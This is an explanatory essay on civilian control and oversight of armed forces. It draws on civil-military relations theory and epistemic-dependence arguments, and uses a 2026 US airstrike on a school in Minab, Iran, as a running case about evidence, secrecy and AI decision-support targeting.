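# Civilian control of the military and what overseers need to know

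## What civilian control and oversight mean, and who carries them out

Civilian control of the military is the principle that people outside the armed forces make or approve the decisions about war and defence. In a democracy these people are elected politicians and the officials they appoint. In theory the principle covers every military decision, from going to war to punishing a sentry who falls asleep. Officers decide only what civilians have delegated to them, as Kohn explains in *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military* (1997). In practice civilians delegate a great deal, because modern war is too complicated for people to run part-time.

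A country needs armed forces that can defeat its enemies, but forces that strong can also harm the country. Civilian control is a response to this old problem. The usual statement of it comes from the political scientist Peter Feaver (1996), who wrote in *The Civil-military Problematique* that the military has to be strong enough to do whatever civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what they authorise.

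A coup is the most obvious failure of civilian control. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) takes three others from Feaver's work: a military can drain the society that pays for it, pull that society into wars it does not want, or resist direction and pursue its own interests. Officers can resist quietly by offering a narrow set of options, predicting nasty consequences, leaking to the press, or carrying out an order in a way that defeats its purpose.

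Blankshain describes democratic government as a chain of delegation, in which the public hands authority to a government, which hands the use of force to the military. The party that delegates, which economists call the principal, usually knows less than the party that acts, called the agent. A voter knows less about defence than the minister does, and the minister knows less about an air raid than the commander who ran it. Scholars disagree about how far civilians have to close that gap by learning to judge military conduct themselves.

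### Control and oversight

Control is the authority to direct the armed forces. Blankshain cites Lindsay Cohn's summary of the research, which finds broad agreement that control requires that civilians have the institutions and authority to give orders, that nobody unduly influence them while they draw up those orders, and that the military obey.

Officers must obey even orders they think are mistaken. In *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, which the National Defense University gives its senior officers to read, Feaver and Kohn (2021) say that civilians have a "right to be wrong". Civilians' authority comes from election and law, not from superior wisdom. This norm is hard on officers who must carry out a bad decision, and Feaver (2024), looking back over thirty years of American experience in *Right or Wrong?*, concedes that it strains military professionalism.

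Oversight means finding out what the armed forces have done or plan to do, judging it, and responding. The response may be a new order, a budget cut, a change in the law, a prosecution or a newspaper story.

A person can take part in oversight without having any control. In the United States, only the president and the secretary of defense may properly give the military orders. Feaver and Kohn explain that other civilians may still ask the military for information if the president or the secretary has tasked them with overseeing military affairs. Officers sometimes resent this, and Feaver and Kohn give their complaint as "I believe in civilian control, but you are the wrong civilian." That is a sound objection to taking orders from a White House aide, but it does not justify refusing to answer the aide's questions.

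The reverse can also happen, when a president is obeyed perfectly but never learns what the orders led to. Brooks has this danger in mind in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy* when she objects to treating obedience as the test of civilian control. Open disobedience is rare in democracies, so their militaries would nearly always pass that test. She uses "civilian control" to mean the whole process, including scrutiny, but the narrower meaning makes it easier to say which part has failed.

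### Who the overseers are

The head of government decides whether to use force and can remove commanders, as President Truman removed General MacArthur in 1951 during the Korean War. Nobody else can change what the armed forces are doing as quickly. But a president or prime minister also runs the rest of the government and sees most military matters only in summary.

The defence minister and the ministry's civilian staff handle daily oversight and can routinely ask for plans, costs and reports. However, they often lack expertise. Brooks points out that officers return to military schools throughout their careers, while civilians have little comparable training. Formal authority does not solve this problem. Brooks cites Anit Mukherjee's study of India, where civil servants are firmly in charge of the military but have too little contact with it and tend to discount its advice. Mukherjee found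 that procurement and defence planning suffered.

A legislature can approve or refuse funding, pass laws, hold hearings and, in some countries, demand documents and block promotions. The US Congress can do all of this, and at least six of its committees oversee some part of national defence. *Called to Testify* (2025), a study of congressional oversight, argues that whether Congress calls civilian defence officials or uniformed officers as witnesses can shape the substance of the debate and the public's idea of who should make defence policy.

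Courts hold individuals to the law. Kohn considers their role supporting but indispensable, because officers who expect to be punished for breaking the law have a reason to obey it. Courts can act only on cases brought to them, and an operation that was foolish but legal will not lead to one.

Inspectors investigate from inside or alongside the government. Germany has a Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, who reports directly to the defence committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The US Department of Defense has an inspector general. Inspectors can rarely order a remedy, so they depend on others to act on their findings. In July 2026, for instance, members of Congress pressed the defence secretary about an inspector general's report on the Pentagon's efforts to limit civilian harm, according to the Truthout opinion article *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary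 School Bombing Is Done* (2026).

The press has no power to compel anyone, so it relies on sources and, increasingly, commercial satellite images. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from journalists. Bloomberg alone spoke to more than two dozen current and former US officials, all anonymous, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

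Voters choose and remove politicians, and their attention gives politicians a reason to investigate. But that attention is limited. Brooks cites 2023 US Army surveys in which half of respondents said they knew little or nothing about military service.

### When civilians disagree

With this many overseers, civilians often don't share a single view. The US Constitution deliberately divides control of the military between Congress, which raises and pays for the army and declares war, and the president, who commands it. The American Institute in Taiwan, which represents US interests there, explains this division as a guard against too strong a presidency.

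Kohn thinks the military should answer to the whole structure of government, not only to the person who commands it. He acknowledges that under this arrangement officers can learn to play one group of civilians off against another. The historian Mackubin Owens, whom Blankshain quotes, finds that when the president and Congress disagree, the US military tends to side with the branch closer to its own views but stops short of disobeying the commander in chief.

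In most democracies the legislature is too weak for that contest to arise. Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald (2023) compared fifteen democracies in *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* and judged that only the German Bundestag matched the US Congress in information, interest and influence. They asked officers in various countries whether they thought about the legislature when making decisions, and most said no or not much.

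The type of constitution explained little of the variation in oversight, which depended more on which committees were responsible for it and how tightly the executive controlled them. In Canada and New Zealand, party discipline usually suppresses oversight. In Britain, which has a similar system, backbenchers are more independent and there is more oversight. In Brazil and Chile, the president completely dominates the legislature. None of these limits on oversight involves military disobedience. In a later book, *Overseen or Overlooked?*, the same three researchers conclude that civilian control is too important to leave to civilians in the executive alone, because they may be tempted to hide problems (Auerswald and colleagues, 2025).

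The aftermath of the school strike in Minab, Iran, fits that description. In March more than 40 senators asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whether US forces had carried out the strike and what the intended target was. In July a smaller group wrote again, citing reports that investigators had submitted their findings in April, and asked for the results by 20 July (Güldoğan, 2026, *US Democratic senators demand Pentagon release investigation into deadly Iran school strike*). By mid-October the Pentagon had released nothing, and the investigation was officially still going on. Hegseth's advisers had told staff they meant to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

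If that account is right, a civilian's own staff is withholding the report from other civilians, and officers who go along with it are doing as they are told. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion. The provision has a weakness, because the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete.

### Four questions about one airstrike

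People who argue about a strike like the one at Minab are often answering different questions. An overseer should establish which question is being asked, because each requires different evidence and skills.

| Question | Evidence needed | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| What was ordered? | Orders, target lists, rules of engagement (the instructions on when forces may fire), records of who approved what | Reading military orders and knowing the chain of command |
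| What happened? | Images from before and after, weapon fragments, system logs, witnesses | Analysis of images and munitions, and knowledge of how targeting works |
| Was it lawful and within orders? | The answers to the first two questions, plus what the people involved knew, or could have found out, at the time | The law of armed conflict and military law |
| Was it wise? | The aim, the alternatives, and the expected gains and costs | Political judgment, with enough military knowledge to test the claimed alternatives |

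The public record contains little about the orders for Minab. The compound was on the target list because the main US intelligence database still classed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The Pentagon has not made public the order or the names of those who approved it.

Outsiders know more about what happened. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military base, and a 2018 picture shows a football pitch and play markings. NDTV, relaying Bloomberg, reports that some US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them in a system not connected to the main database. Outsiders learned this through leaks, since confirming it requires access to the military's own records. Basic points are still in dispute. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children,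 while Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American, although Reuters had reported in March that the military's own initial inquiry found US forces likely responsible. The Iranian figure and the president's remark appear in The Straits Times' *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

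A crew that fires at a listed target is following its orders, but the attack may still be unlawful if its planners failed to take feasible precautions to check what was at the site. Iranian officials call the strike a war crime. The United States replies that it never intentionally targets civilians. That reply concerns intent and leaves open whether the planners took those precautions, so it matters legally who knew about the 2019 notes.

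Whether a military action is wise is a separate question from whether it is legal. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the urgency had cut the time for finalising targets. Even if lawyers had cleared every strike, the pace could still have been a mistake. To judge it, an overseer has to know what disadvantages a slower campaign would have had, and the officers who planned the fast one are best placed to estimate them.

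### Classified information

Much of this evidence is classified, meaning that the government restricts access to it by law because disclosure could damage national security. Governments grade classified material by how much harm they expect disclosure to cause; the US grades are confidential, secret and top secret. To see it, an official normally needs both a security clearance, which follows a background check, and a job-related reason. The executive branch usually decides what to classify and when to release it, so overseers often need permission from the branch they oversee. Many members of the defence committees that Saideman and colleagues studied had no access to classified material.

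Legislators who read secret reports must also keep them secret, so a legislator may know that a minister's public account is false and be unable to say so openly. The usual solution is to produce two versions of a report. The senators who wrote about Minab in July asked for the full findings for Congress and an unclassified version for the public. Classification can protect secrets worth keeping, such as the identity of an informant or the limits of a sensor, but it can also hide an embarrassment, and a person without access cannot easily tell which.

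### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Two kinds of military technology complicate the overseer's work, and public debate often runs them together.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Israeli-made Harpy is a standard example. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until its sensor detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar and explodes. People choose the area and the type of target, but nobody approves the particular radar it attacks.

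An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a human to approve. The US military used one in Iran, Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines satellite imagery, surveillance and other intelligence, and it helped to generate and prioritise targets. The admiral in charge of the campaign said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) concludes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school in Minab.

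Overseers should ask for different evidence about decision-support software than about autonomous weapons. With decision-support software, a person approved the target, and the overseer should find out what the screen showed, how long that person had, and what they checked. With an autonomous weapon, there may be no approval of the individual target to examine. The order covers an area, a period and a class of objects, so the overseer needs to know what the people who activated the weapon had reason to expect it to hit.

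## Whether oversight requires civilians to judge the military for themselves

Most of the evidence about an airstrike starts out in the hands of the force that carried it out. An overseer could simply ask that force what happened and accept the answer. The case against stopping there runs as follows:

1. Armed force is legitimate in a democracy only if the people who use it answer for it.
2. Holding people to account means telling good conduct from bad.
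3. An overseer who has only the word of the body under review cannot tell good conduct from bad.
4. So oversight requires independent judgment, meaning a conclusion that does not rest only on that body's word.

This is the presupposition argument, according to which accountability presupposes an ability to judge. The conclusion includes the word "only" because overseers may listen to officers, and usually have to, but they also need something else.

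### Testing the premises

Even a minimal definition of democracy supports the claim that soldiers must answer for the force they use. Van Buuren's definition in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025) requires only that voters control political decisions, whatever those decisions are. Citizens may hand power to representatives if they can remove them, have real alternatives to choose from and know enough to compare the alternatives. Soldiers who answered to nobody would hold power that voters could not take back. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* sets a higher standard, under which a government owes citizens reasons they can understand. If a government's main reason for going to war turns out to be false, people may doubt both its case for the war and its respect for them.

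Consent in advance does not replace accountability afterwards, because a legislature that votes for a war agrees to a plan that leaves most individual acts open. Van Buuren similarly argues that legislators who fund a nuclear arsenal have not consented to any particular use of it. The requirement for accountability applies to the system as a whole, so one unexplained strike does not make an army illegitimate, though never explaining any might.

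The claim that accountability means telling good conduct from bad also has an apparent exception. A navy could dismiss every captain whose ship runs aground, without asking whose fault it was. This rule is easy to apply and makes captains careful, although it punishes unlucky captains and spares reckless ones who happen to avoid running aground. It works because nobody can dispute that a ship is aground. In war, people often dispute the result. After the school strike in Minab, people argued about whose missile it was and how many people it killed, so even an overseer who judged only by results would first have had to establish those facts.

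The third premise is too strong. The military's word can be good evidence, depending on what the military would have said if it had behaved badly. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 strikes involve misconduct, and the military calls its conduct proper after 95 per cent of the proper strikes and 90 per cent of the improper ones. An overseer would then receive 945 reports of proper conduct, of which 90 would be false. The chance of misconduct after such a report would be about 9.5 per cent, barely below the original 10 per cent. If the military instead admitted misconduct after nine in ten of the improper strikes, a report of proper conduct would lower the chance to about 1 per cent.

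When a military's reports admit little misconduct, civilian overseers cannot tell from the reports alone whether officers are hiding it or have little to admit. An admission is more informative, since armed forces seldom gain by inventing their own failures.

Honest officers can mislead too. Bland (1999), in *Managing the 'Expert Problem' in Civil-Military Relations*, observes that senior officers and defence officials hold a monopoly on technical and operational expertise. Governments also have them carry out policy, which invites them to interpret it. An officer may interpret an instruction differently from how the minister meant it, then sincerely report success in carrying it out.

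The premise should therefore say that an overseer cannot tell good conduct from bad if it has only the word of the body it oversees *and no separate reason to trust that word*. This addition allows for justified trust, and much of the disagreement is about what could justify it.

### The right to be wrong

One objection to the argument is that civilians do not need to be good judges. If they have a right to be wrong, a president needs no special wisdom to give an order, and may seem to need none to review how officers carried it out.

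In an example from Feaver and Kohn, a president wants to keep an aircraft carrier and its escorts off a hostile coast indefinitely to strengthen his diplomats' bargaining position. Officers can explain the logistics and the effects on later naval operations, but the president may still give the order, and the navy must comply. Now suppose that six months later the navy tells him half the ships must come home for repairs. Whether that is true doesn't depend on his having won an election. If he believes a false report, he has not exercised his right to be wrong, because the navy has in effect made the decision for him.

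Civilian leaders' right to be wrong protects their power to command the military, but it does not enable anyone to hold others to account. Democracies can tolerate politicians' mistakes because voters can remove the people who make them, so the right itself depends on voters being able to hold politicians to account. Voters who cannot tell a bad order from a good order carried out badly may punish a minister for the army's failure, or forgive one who wrongly blames the army.

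Feaver and Kohn themselves include some access to information in the right. They say that civilians are entitled to hear workable options that fit their own aims, if only to learn why those options would fail. Officers who hide options or information undermine the process.

The objection does limit the presupposition argument. If ministers needed sound judgment to have the authority to give orders, officers could refuse any minister they thought ignorant. The argument is about what overseers need to do their job, and it gives officers no right to test them.

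### Relying on experts

It may seem odd to demand independent judgment from civilians when people judge so little independently. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) considers beliefs he holds without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that it is rational for him to hold such a belief because he has good reasons to think that other people have good reasons for it.

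His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number. People who run such experiments have to trust one another, so a layperson cannot check the result alone.

Hardwig concludes that people who insist on thinking for themselves about everything end up with worse beliefs. Consulting a second expert only gives them another person to depend on. They can raise objections, but only experts can judge whether those objections are sound. A defence minister who followed this reasoning would question the generals and then accept their answers.

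However, Hardwig allows an exception to deference that covers much of oversight. Laypeople may rationally refuse to defer to an expert they suspect of having a stake in the outcome, lying, refusing to admit a mistake or covering for peers. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can expose bias by testing the claim itself. An air force that investigates its own strike has a stake in the finding and colleagues to protect. A legislator might therefore accept its figures for a bomb's blast radius but doubt its finding that nobody was careless. The air force's stake justifies that doubt but does not show that the finding is wrong, so a legislator who wants to know whether anyone was careless has to find evidence elsewhere.

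Hardwig adds that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. Suppose a minister relies on a general's statement, a committee relies on the minister's, and a newspaper relies on the committee's. The public then hears four statements that rest on at most one inquiry, or on none if the general was guessing.

Thomas Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, also rejects the demand that people grasp the reasons for their actions at first hand, since they do well by relying on doctors and mechanics. In his chapter of Mansbridge's collection *Deliberative Systems* (2012), he divides the work of democracy on this basis. Citizens choose society's basic aims, including the trade-offs between values and the limits on what the state may do. Politicians negotiate between competing sets of aims, and legislators, administrators and experts work out the means. He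 thinks citizens have the talent to study policy, but jobs and families limit their time for it. They learn about their own values and interests from everyday life, but not about how a minimum wage affects unemployment.

Under this scheme, citizens are in charge only if everyone else faithfully pursues their aims, which Christiano calls "a very big if". He proposes four safeguards, but each has problems when applied to armed forces.

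| Safeguard | How it works | Difficulty with armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Solidarity | People with shared aims or backgrounds trust each other to pursue those aims without much monitoring | Officers may feel more solidarity with one another than with civilians |
| Overlapping understanding | An economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician, who explains it to voters | Secrecy breaks the chain, and each explanation may lose the detail needed to choose between rival accounts |
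| Competition | Parties and interest groups have their own experts, who expose their rivals' errors | Outside experts often lack the military's data |
| Sanctions | Experts lose their reputations, officials their posts and parties their elections | Nobody can punish an error that stays secret |

Competition and sanctions both depend on somebody noticing that a task has gone wrong. Christiano's chapter therefore has citizens not only choose aims but also evaluate how well the rest of the system pursues them. His division of labour organises independent judgment among many people, but it does not show that a democracy can do without such judgment.

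### Aims, means and expert guardians

Christiano's scheme also requires that aims and means be separate enough for one group to choose the aims and another the means. Feaver and Kohn report a journalist's summary of the military version, in which civilians say where they want to go and leave the driving to the officers. This works well for some decisions, such as which radio a tank should carry, because few citizens have values that bear on the choice.

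Other technical decisions involve a trade-off that citizens were never asked about. Suppose a government tells its air force to win quickly and to spare civilians, and the air force has ten analysts who each work twelve hours a day. If planners choose to hit 1,000 targets on the first day, the analysts have about seven minutes to check each one, compared with 36 minutes for 200 targets. The government has not specified how much speed to give up for the extra 29 minutes per target, so the planners decide. Citizens could hardly have decided this in advance either without knowing the consequences of a slower campaign.

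Feaver and Kohn hold that no fixed line separates civilian from military matters and that civilian leaders decide where to draw it. To draw it sensibly, those leaders have to recognise when a technical choice involves a trade-off of this kind.

A bolder proposal is to let experts decide the trade-offs as well. The political scientist Robert Dahl calls this guardianship in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. Under guardianship, an idea that goes back to Plato, a small elite rules because it has the moral understanding and technical knowledge to find the public good and the virtue to pursue it. Dahl tests the idea on nuclear weapons, where it should work best because few policies are as complex and none has such large potential consequences. He had acknowledged the weakness of the democratic alternative in 1953, when he wrote that democratic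 processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016).

Dahl still rejects guardianship, first because nuclear strategy raises many moral questions, such as whether a state may risk nuclear war to deter one, which targets it may hit, and when it should surrender. Expertise in missiles gives nobody special skill at answering these questions, and he suspects it may even dull the moral sense.

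Experts' technical judgments also rest on assumptions that are not technical. American planners decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics warned on common-sense grounds that the Soviet Union would do the same and that arms control would become harder, and both happened. By the time Dahl was writing, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single-warhead missiles.

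Even perfect information would leave some choices open. Dahl imagines two strategies, one of which is more likely to prevent nuclear war but would lead to the death of virtually the whole US population if war came. The other is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. If we invent probabilities of war of 10 per cent under the first strategy and 40 per cent under the second, expected deaths are the same, about a tenth of the population. Choosing between them means deciding how much worse it is to lose the whole population than a quarter of it, and no expert can settle that for everyone else.

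A defender of guardianship can answer that today's nuclear planners are not true guardians, and that a country should train some people in ethics as well as strategy. Dahl replies that no single discipline combines the two. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to select and train guardians or to remove unsuitable ones, and he expects power would corrupt those who ruled.

The best reply to Dahl is that citizens can reject guardianship and still defer to officers. Dahl himself distinguishes authority that a people delegates and can take back from authority that it gives away permanently. Officers in a democracy have only the delegated kind, so a citizen could accept Dahl's whole case and still choose to trust the generals, while keeping the power to overrule them. And even if experts have no special moral skill, voters do not necessarily have more.

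Civilians don't have to make every military decision themselves, because they can delegate authority and take it back. But the power to take it back is of little use if they never learn when to use it. If they hear about failures only from the officers concerned, they have in practice given up the authority they meant to delegate.

### Secret operations

Making some evidence public would defeat the policy it concerns. Dennis Thompson's *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) presents this as a dilemma, because democracy requires publicity but some policies that a democracy might properly adopt require secrecy. For example, a hostage rescue will probably fail if the government announces it in advance.

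Some theorists treat competition for votes as the main instrument of democratic control. Rahul Sagar argues in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that this works only if voters and rival candidates can get the information they need to judge the government's performance.

A state secret is not necessarily undemocratic. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) accepts that human rights and democratic citizenship both support a right to government information, but argues that they also limit that right. The harder problem is deciding which secrets are legitimate when most people cannot see them.

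Thompson answers that the decision to allow secrecy should itself be public. Citizens can debate whether the police may use unmarked cars without learning which cars they are. This works for familiar practices, but a general rule can cover things that few people had in mind when they accepted it. The Blog of the APA (2026) describes how Polish leaders secretly helped the US programme of extraordinary rendition, which moved terrorism suspects between countries outside normal legal procedures. They saw the American alliance as protection against Russia and considered their help a necessary security measure. Poles could not have learned of this help from a public rule that protected intelligence shared with allies. Giving selected legislators a legal right to see secrets would have helped, although voters would then have had to rely on the legislators' word.

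The political scientist Michael Colaresi argues that a government can keep an operation secret while secrecy is useful, provided that legislators, journalists and citizens can uncover the facts afterwards. Officials who expect this scrutiny have a reason to behave well during the operation, and the public has a reason to support them before it knows the details.

For this to work, officials must not control when the evidence is released. If the Pentagon does hold back the Minab report until after the November elections, voters won't have its evidence when they vote.

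Later disclosure also cannot undo the harm, and an outdated target list can cause further deaths while the report on the first mistake stays secret. By the time the facts come out, witnesses may have forgotten details and the responsible officials may have retired.

Nuclear war is the extreme case. Van Buuren points out that a leader facing incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and that nobody can reverse the decision afterwards. There may be no electorate left to hold anyone to account. Judgment is then useful only if it is made beforehand, about the plans, the rules and who has the authority to launch. There is often more time for this than a few minutes. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a nuclear first strike if Soviet forces attacked Europe.

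### What kind of independence the argument supports

The presupposition argument survives these objections, but "independent judgment" could mean equal expertise, independent sources of evidence, or trust in a sound process.

The argument does not require overseers to know as much about war as the officers they oversee, because a person can discover that an account is false without being able to do the job it describes. A parent, for example, can tell that a surgeon operated on the wrong leg. Equal expertise is also unattainable, since even Hardwig's physicists could not check all of one another's work. A legislature that tried to achieve it would probably fill its defence committee with retired officers, who might keep their old loyalties.

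Independent evidence comes from sources the military does not control, such as commercial satellite images, hospital records, survivors' testimony or an outside munitions expert. An overseer may need experts to interpret this evidence, and if they disagree, Alvin Goldman's tests for choosing between experts are useful. The overseer still depends on other people, as Hardwig would insist. But if the evidence would have been different had the military's account been false, its agreement with that account confirms it.

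An overseer who trusted a sound investigation process would not have to examine most strikes herself. She would instead ask whether the investigators came from outside the unit, whether they could see the original logs, and whether anyone recorded dissenting views. Hardwig's argument favours this approach, and a busy minister could hardly manage without it. However, the overseer needs a reason to believe that the process works as described. If her only reason is the military's own description, she is again relying solely on the military's word.

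The argument therefore supports independent sources of evidence, but it does not require them for every strike. If outsiders check a sample of the military's investigations and the military's findings hold up, an overseer has grounds to trust the process in the unchecked cases. In the invented example, such a sample would help the overseer find out whether her military admits one improper strike in ten or nine in ten, and so how far to trust what it tells her.

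An overseer cannot determine from evidence alone whether a faster campaign was worth the danger to civilians. Officers can tell her the disadvantages of a slower campaign, and she should check what they say. But they have no special authority on how to weigh those disadvantages against civilian lives, so civilians have to make that judgment for themselves.

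## Deciding how much to leave to officers' judgment

Civilian leaders have to weigh the speed of a campaign against civilian lives. They cannot do this for every target, so they must choose which decisions to leave to officers. Take again the government that tells its air force to win quickly and to spare civilians. Somebody has to decide how many targets to strike each day. The minister could leave the number to the commander, set it herself, or have him propose one and question him about it. The main theories of civil-military relations favour different answers, and what the minister needs to know depends on which theory she follows.

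### A separate sphere for officers

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington would have left the number to the commander. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), he distinguished two ways to control armed forces. Under subjective control, a civilian group such as a party, a class or a parliament brings the military under its own power, often by making its supporters officers. Huntington objected that a gain for one civilian group is not a gain for civilians in general, because the groups compete, and that choosing officers for their politics makes armies worse at fighting.

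Under objective control, civilians give a professional officer corps autonomy in military matters. In return, the officers stay out of politics and serve any legitimate government. Classics of Strategy's essay on *The Soldier and the State* describes this as a bargain in which officers make operational and tactical decisions while civilians decide policy and grand strategy.

Huntington expected officers to obey civilians because they are professionals. Like doctors, officers have a special skill, a duty to the society they serve, and a strong sense of belonging to one body. Their skill is managing violence, and an officer who spends a career mastering it, away from politics, comes to regard politics as somebody else's job. Atkinson (2015), in *The Limits of Military Officers' Duty to Obey Civilian Orders*, reduces the theory to one principle, that the less competent should defer to the more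 competent. Civilians should therefore defer to officers on military means, and officers to civilians on the aims of the state, because each group knows more about its own area.

Under objective control, the minister has to know what she wants to achieve and whom to put in command, but not how an analyst checks a target. This is much of the theory's appeal, since few ministers have time to learn such details. Objective control also keeps party politics out of officers' careers, so a new government inherits a force that will obey it.

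Means and aims are hard to separate, and Huntington admitted that strategy and policy overlap considerably. *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (Brooks 2020) recounts that he told commanders who run into a question of policy to stand aside and let civilians decide it. But a commander can do this only if he recognises that the question is one of policy. If he thinks the number of targets is only a matter of staff hours, he will set it himself, and the minister will never find out that she had a choice.

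Huntington also wrote that the statesman's superior political wisdom "must be accepted as a fact", but Atkinson finds little evidence for it in the book. An officer who obeys politicians because they are wise has a reason to stop obeying when he meets a foolish one. Civilians' right to be wrong is a firmer basis for obedience because it applies even when the politician is foolish.

Huntington did not think his own country met his conditions. In *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (Huntington, 1956), he argued that the US Constitution had come to obstruct civilian control, partly because the president and Congress compete for officers' support. He also thought American liberalism was hostile to the military outlook. As Atkinson (2023) observes, he therefore ended his book by recommending military values to civilians, having begun it by asking officers to obey them.

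The historical record counts against Huntington's theory. According to an essay from the Ashbrook Center (2007), the theory does not fit the Cold War, and American officers in the late nineteenth century were less isolated than Huntington claimed. Feaver, whose agency theory treats the military as an agent that civilians have to monitor, found that Cold War politicians did monitor their officers, and that professionalism did not stop officers from working against civilian wishes.

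### Orders an officer may refuse

Huntington set limits on obedience, and Atkinson goes through them in detail.

| Kind of order | Huntington's answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Militarily absurd and without political implications, as when Hitler decided whether single battalions should advance or retreat | The officer may disobey | The officer decides whether politics is involved |
| Politically foolish, such as starting a war the generals expect to lose | The officer advises, then obeys | The officer may foresee the disaster better than the politician |
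| Apparently illegal | A court should decide; failing that, the officer studies the law and gives considerable weight to the civilian's opinion | Military and civilian lawyers may disagree |
| Immoral, such as exterminating the people of an occupied territory | The officer keeps his own moral judgment, but should obey in all but the most extreme cases | Huntington never clearly says that he must refuse even this order |

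The exception for absurd orders is narrower than it looks, because civilians seldom give tactical orders without a political purpose, although they may not explain it. Suppose a minister forbids her air force to bomb a bridge that enemy tanks are using. The order may seem like military nonsense to the commander, but he must obey it if she wants the bridge for refugees or has promised an ally to spare it. A commander who assumes that such orders have no political purpose can widen the exception until it covers most orders he dislikes.

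When the US government approved harsh interrogation methods after the attacks of September 2001, civilian lawyers in the Justice Department found the methods lawful, while military lawyers thought they might amount to torture. Atkinson suspects the military lawyers had the better case. If so, a rule that officers should presume the civilians are right would have favoured the worse legal opinion.

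Atkinson wants to replace Huntington's separate exceptions with one standard, the common good, which would bind both politicians and officers. This standard would rule out genocide, but it would also give officers far more room to refuse orders, because people who disagree about a policy nearly always disagree about the common good. A court can later rule on whether an order was illegal, but nobody has comparable authority to rule on whether it served the common good, so in practice officers would be judging their own refusals.

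### Professionals with reasons to intervene

The British political scientist Samuel Finer thought Huntington misunderstood how professional officers think. In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), he argued that professionalism can itself push officers into politics, and he gave three motives. Officers may come to see themselves as servants of the nation rather than of the government in office, which lets them oppose that government for the nation's sake. As specialists, they may insist that only they can judge how large the army should be or what weapons it needs. And officers trained to fight foreign enemies may resent orders to suppress their own citizens.

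Huntington could answer that an officer who meddles in politics is not truly professional, but then no coup could count as evidence against his theory. Brooks points out that this answer makes the theory circular, because Huntington measured professionalism partly by the absence of political behaviour.

Sociologists have since come closer to Finer's view. In the 1950s, Brooks explains, they mostly saw professions as altruistic bodies that clients could trust. By the 1970s they had noticed that professions also protect their members' status and compete for control over kinds of work. An officer corps that behaves like other professions will therefore defend its control over military work. In surveys from 1998 and 2009, majorities of US officers said military leaders should insist on which units to send abroad, rather than just advise. The Ashbrook essay finds that many officers take this view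 from Huntington himself, interpreting autonomy as a right to have their advice followed.

Finer saw the safeguard as a separate belief in civilian supremacy, together with a government effective enough that few people see a need for the army to step in. A minister who follows him would not assume that a highly trained force is obedient. If her generals said that only they could judge how large the army should be, she would ask how much of that claim was technical. But Finer wrote mainly about why armies seize or threaten power, so his theory helps little in deciding who should choose the number of targets in a settled democracy where nobody expects a coup.

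### How separate spheres weaken scrutiny

Brooks's complaint is about settled democracies. She argues that American officers learn Huntington's ideas from the start of their careers and that these ideas contradict themselves in three ways, which she calls paradoxes.

A ban on all political activity can encourage it, because an officer who believes that professionals are apolitical by definition may not notice the political effects of what he does. For example, a general who resigns in protest just before a president's decision can turn the public against it, even if he acted purely from conscience. In the late 1990s, 28 per cent of veterans who had served at high levels thought it appropriate for an officer to leave in protest over an unwise order. By 2013 the figure was 63 per cent.

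Officers can obey every order while civilians lose control of the war, and this is the paradox that matters most for oversight. Brooks traces it first to how the two sides talk. Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained in 2015 that officers learn to start from a clear objective, prepare options with high, medium and low risk, and pick the middle one. Elected officials begin by asking what options exist, then work back to an objective. If officers expect civilians to set the aim and leave the rest to them, they will see that approach as poor leadership. The minister in the example also needs to see the options before she can settle the aim.

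Most organisations dislike outside interference, but officers who believe in a separate military sphere can also object on principle to a civilian's questions about operations. Many officers also distrust civilians' motives. Brooks cites a 2009 survey in which 55 per cent of the army officers who responded agreed that civilians' instructions to the military are often driven mainly by partisan politics.

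Civilians can adopt the same beliefs and stop asking questions. During his first term, President Trump said he was letting the military do its job, and that officers no longer had to call him for approval before going into battle. He loosened the rules of engagement in several countries and went months without speaking to his top commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The Defense Department also released less information. From October 2017 the US command in Afghanistan kept secret the Afghan security forces' casualties and its measures of their performance, although a large part of the more than $120 billion spent on reconstruction had gone to training them. In April 2019 the command stopped regularly assessing how many people lived under Taliban control. The inspector general for Afghan reconstruction complained that almost every measure of success or failure was now either classified or no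 longer collected. In a memo that May, the Pentagon told officials they could give Congress summary briefings instead of actual plans and orders.

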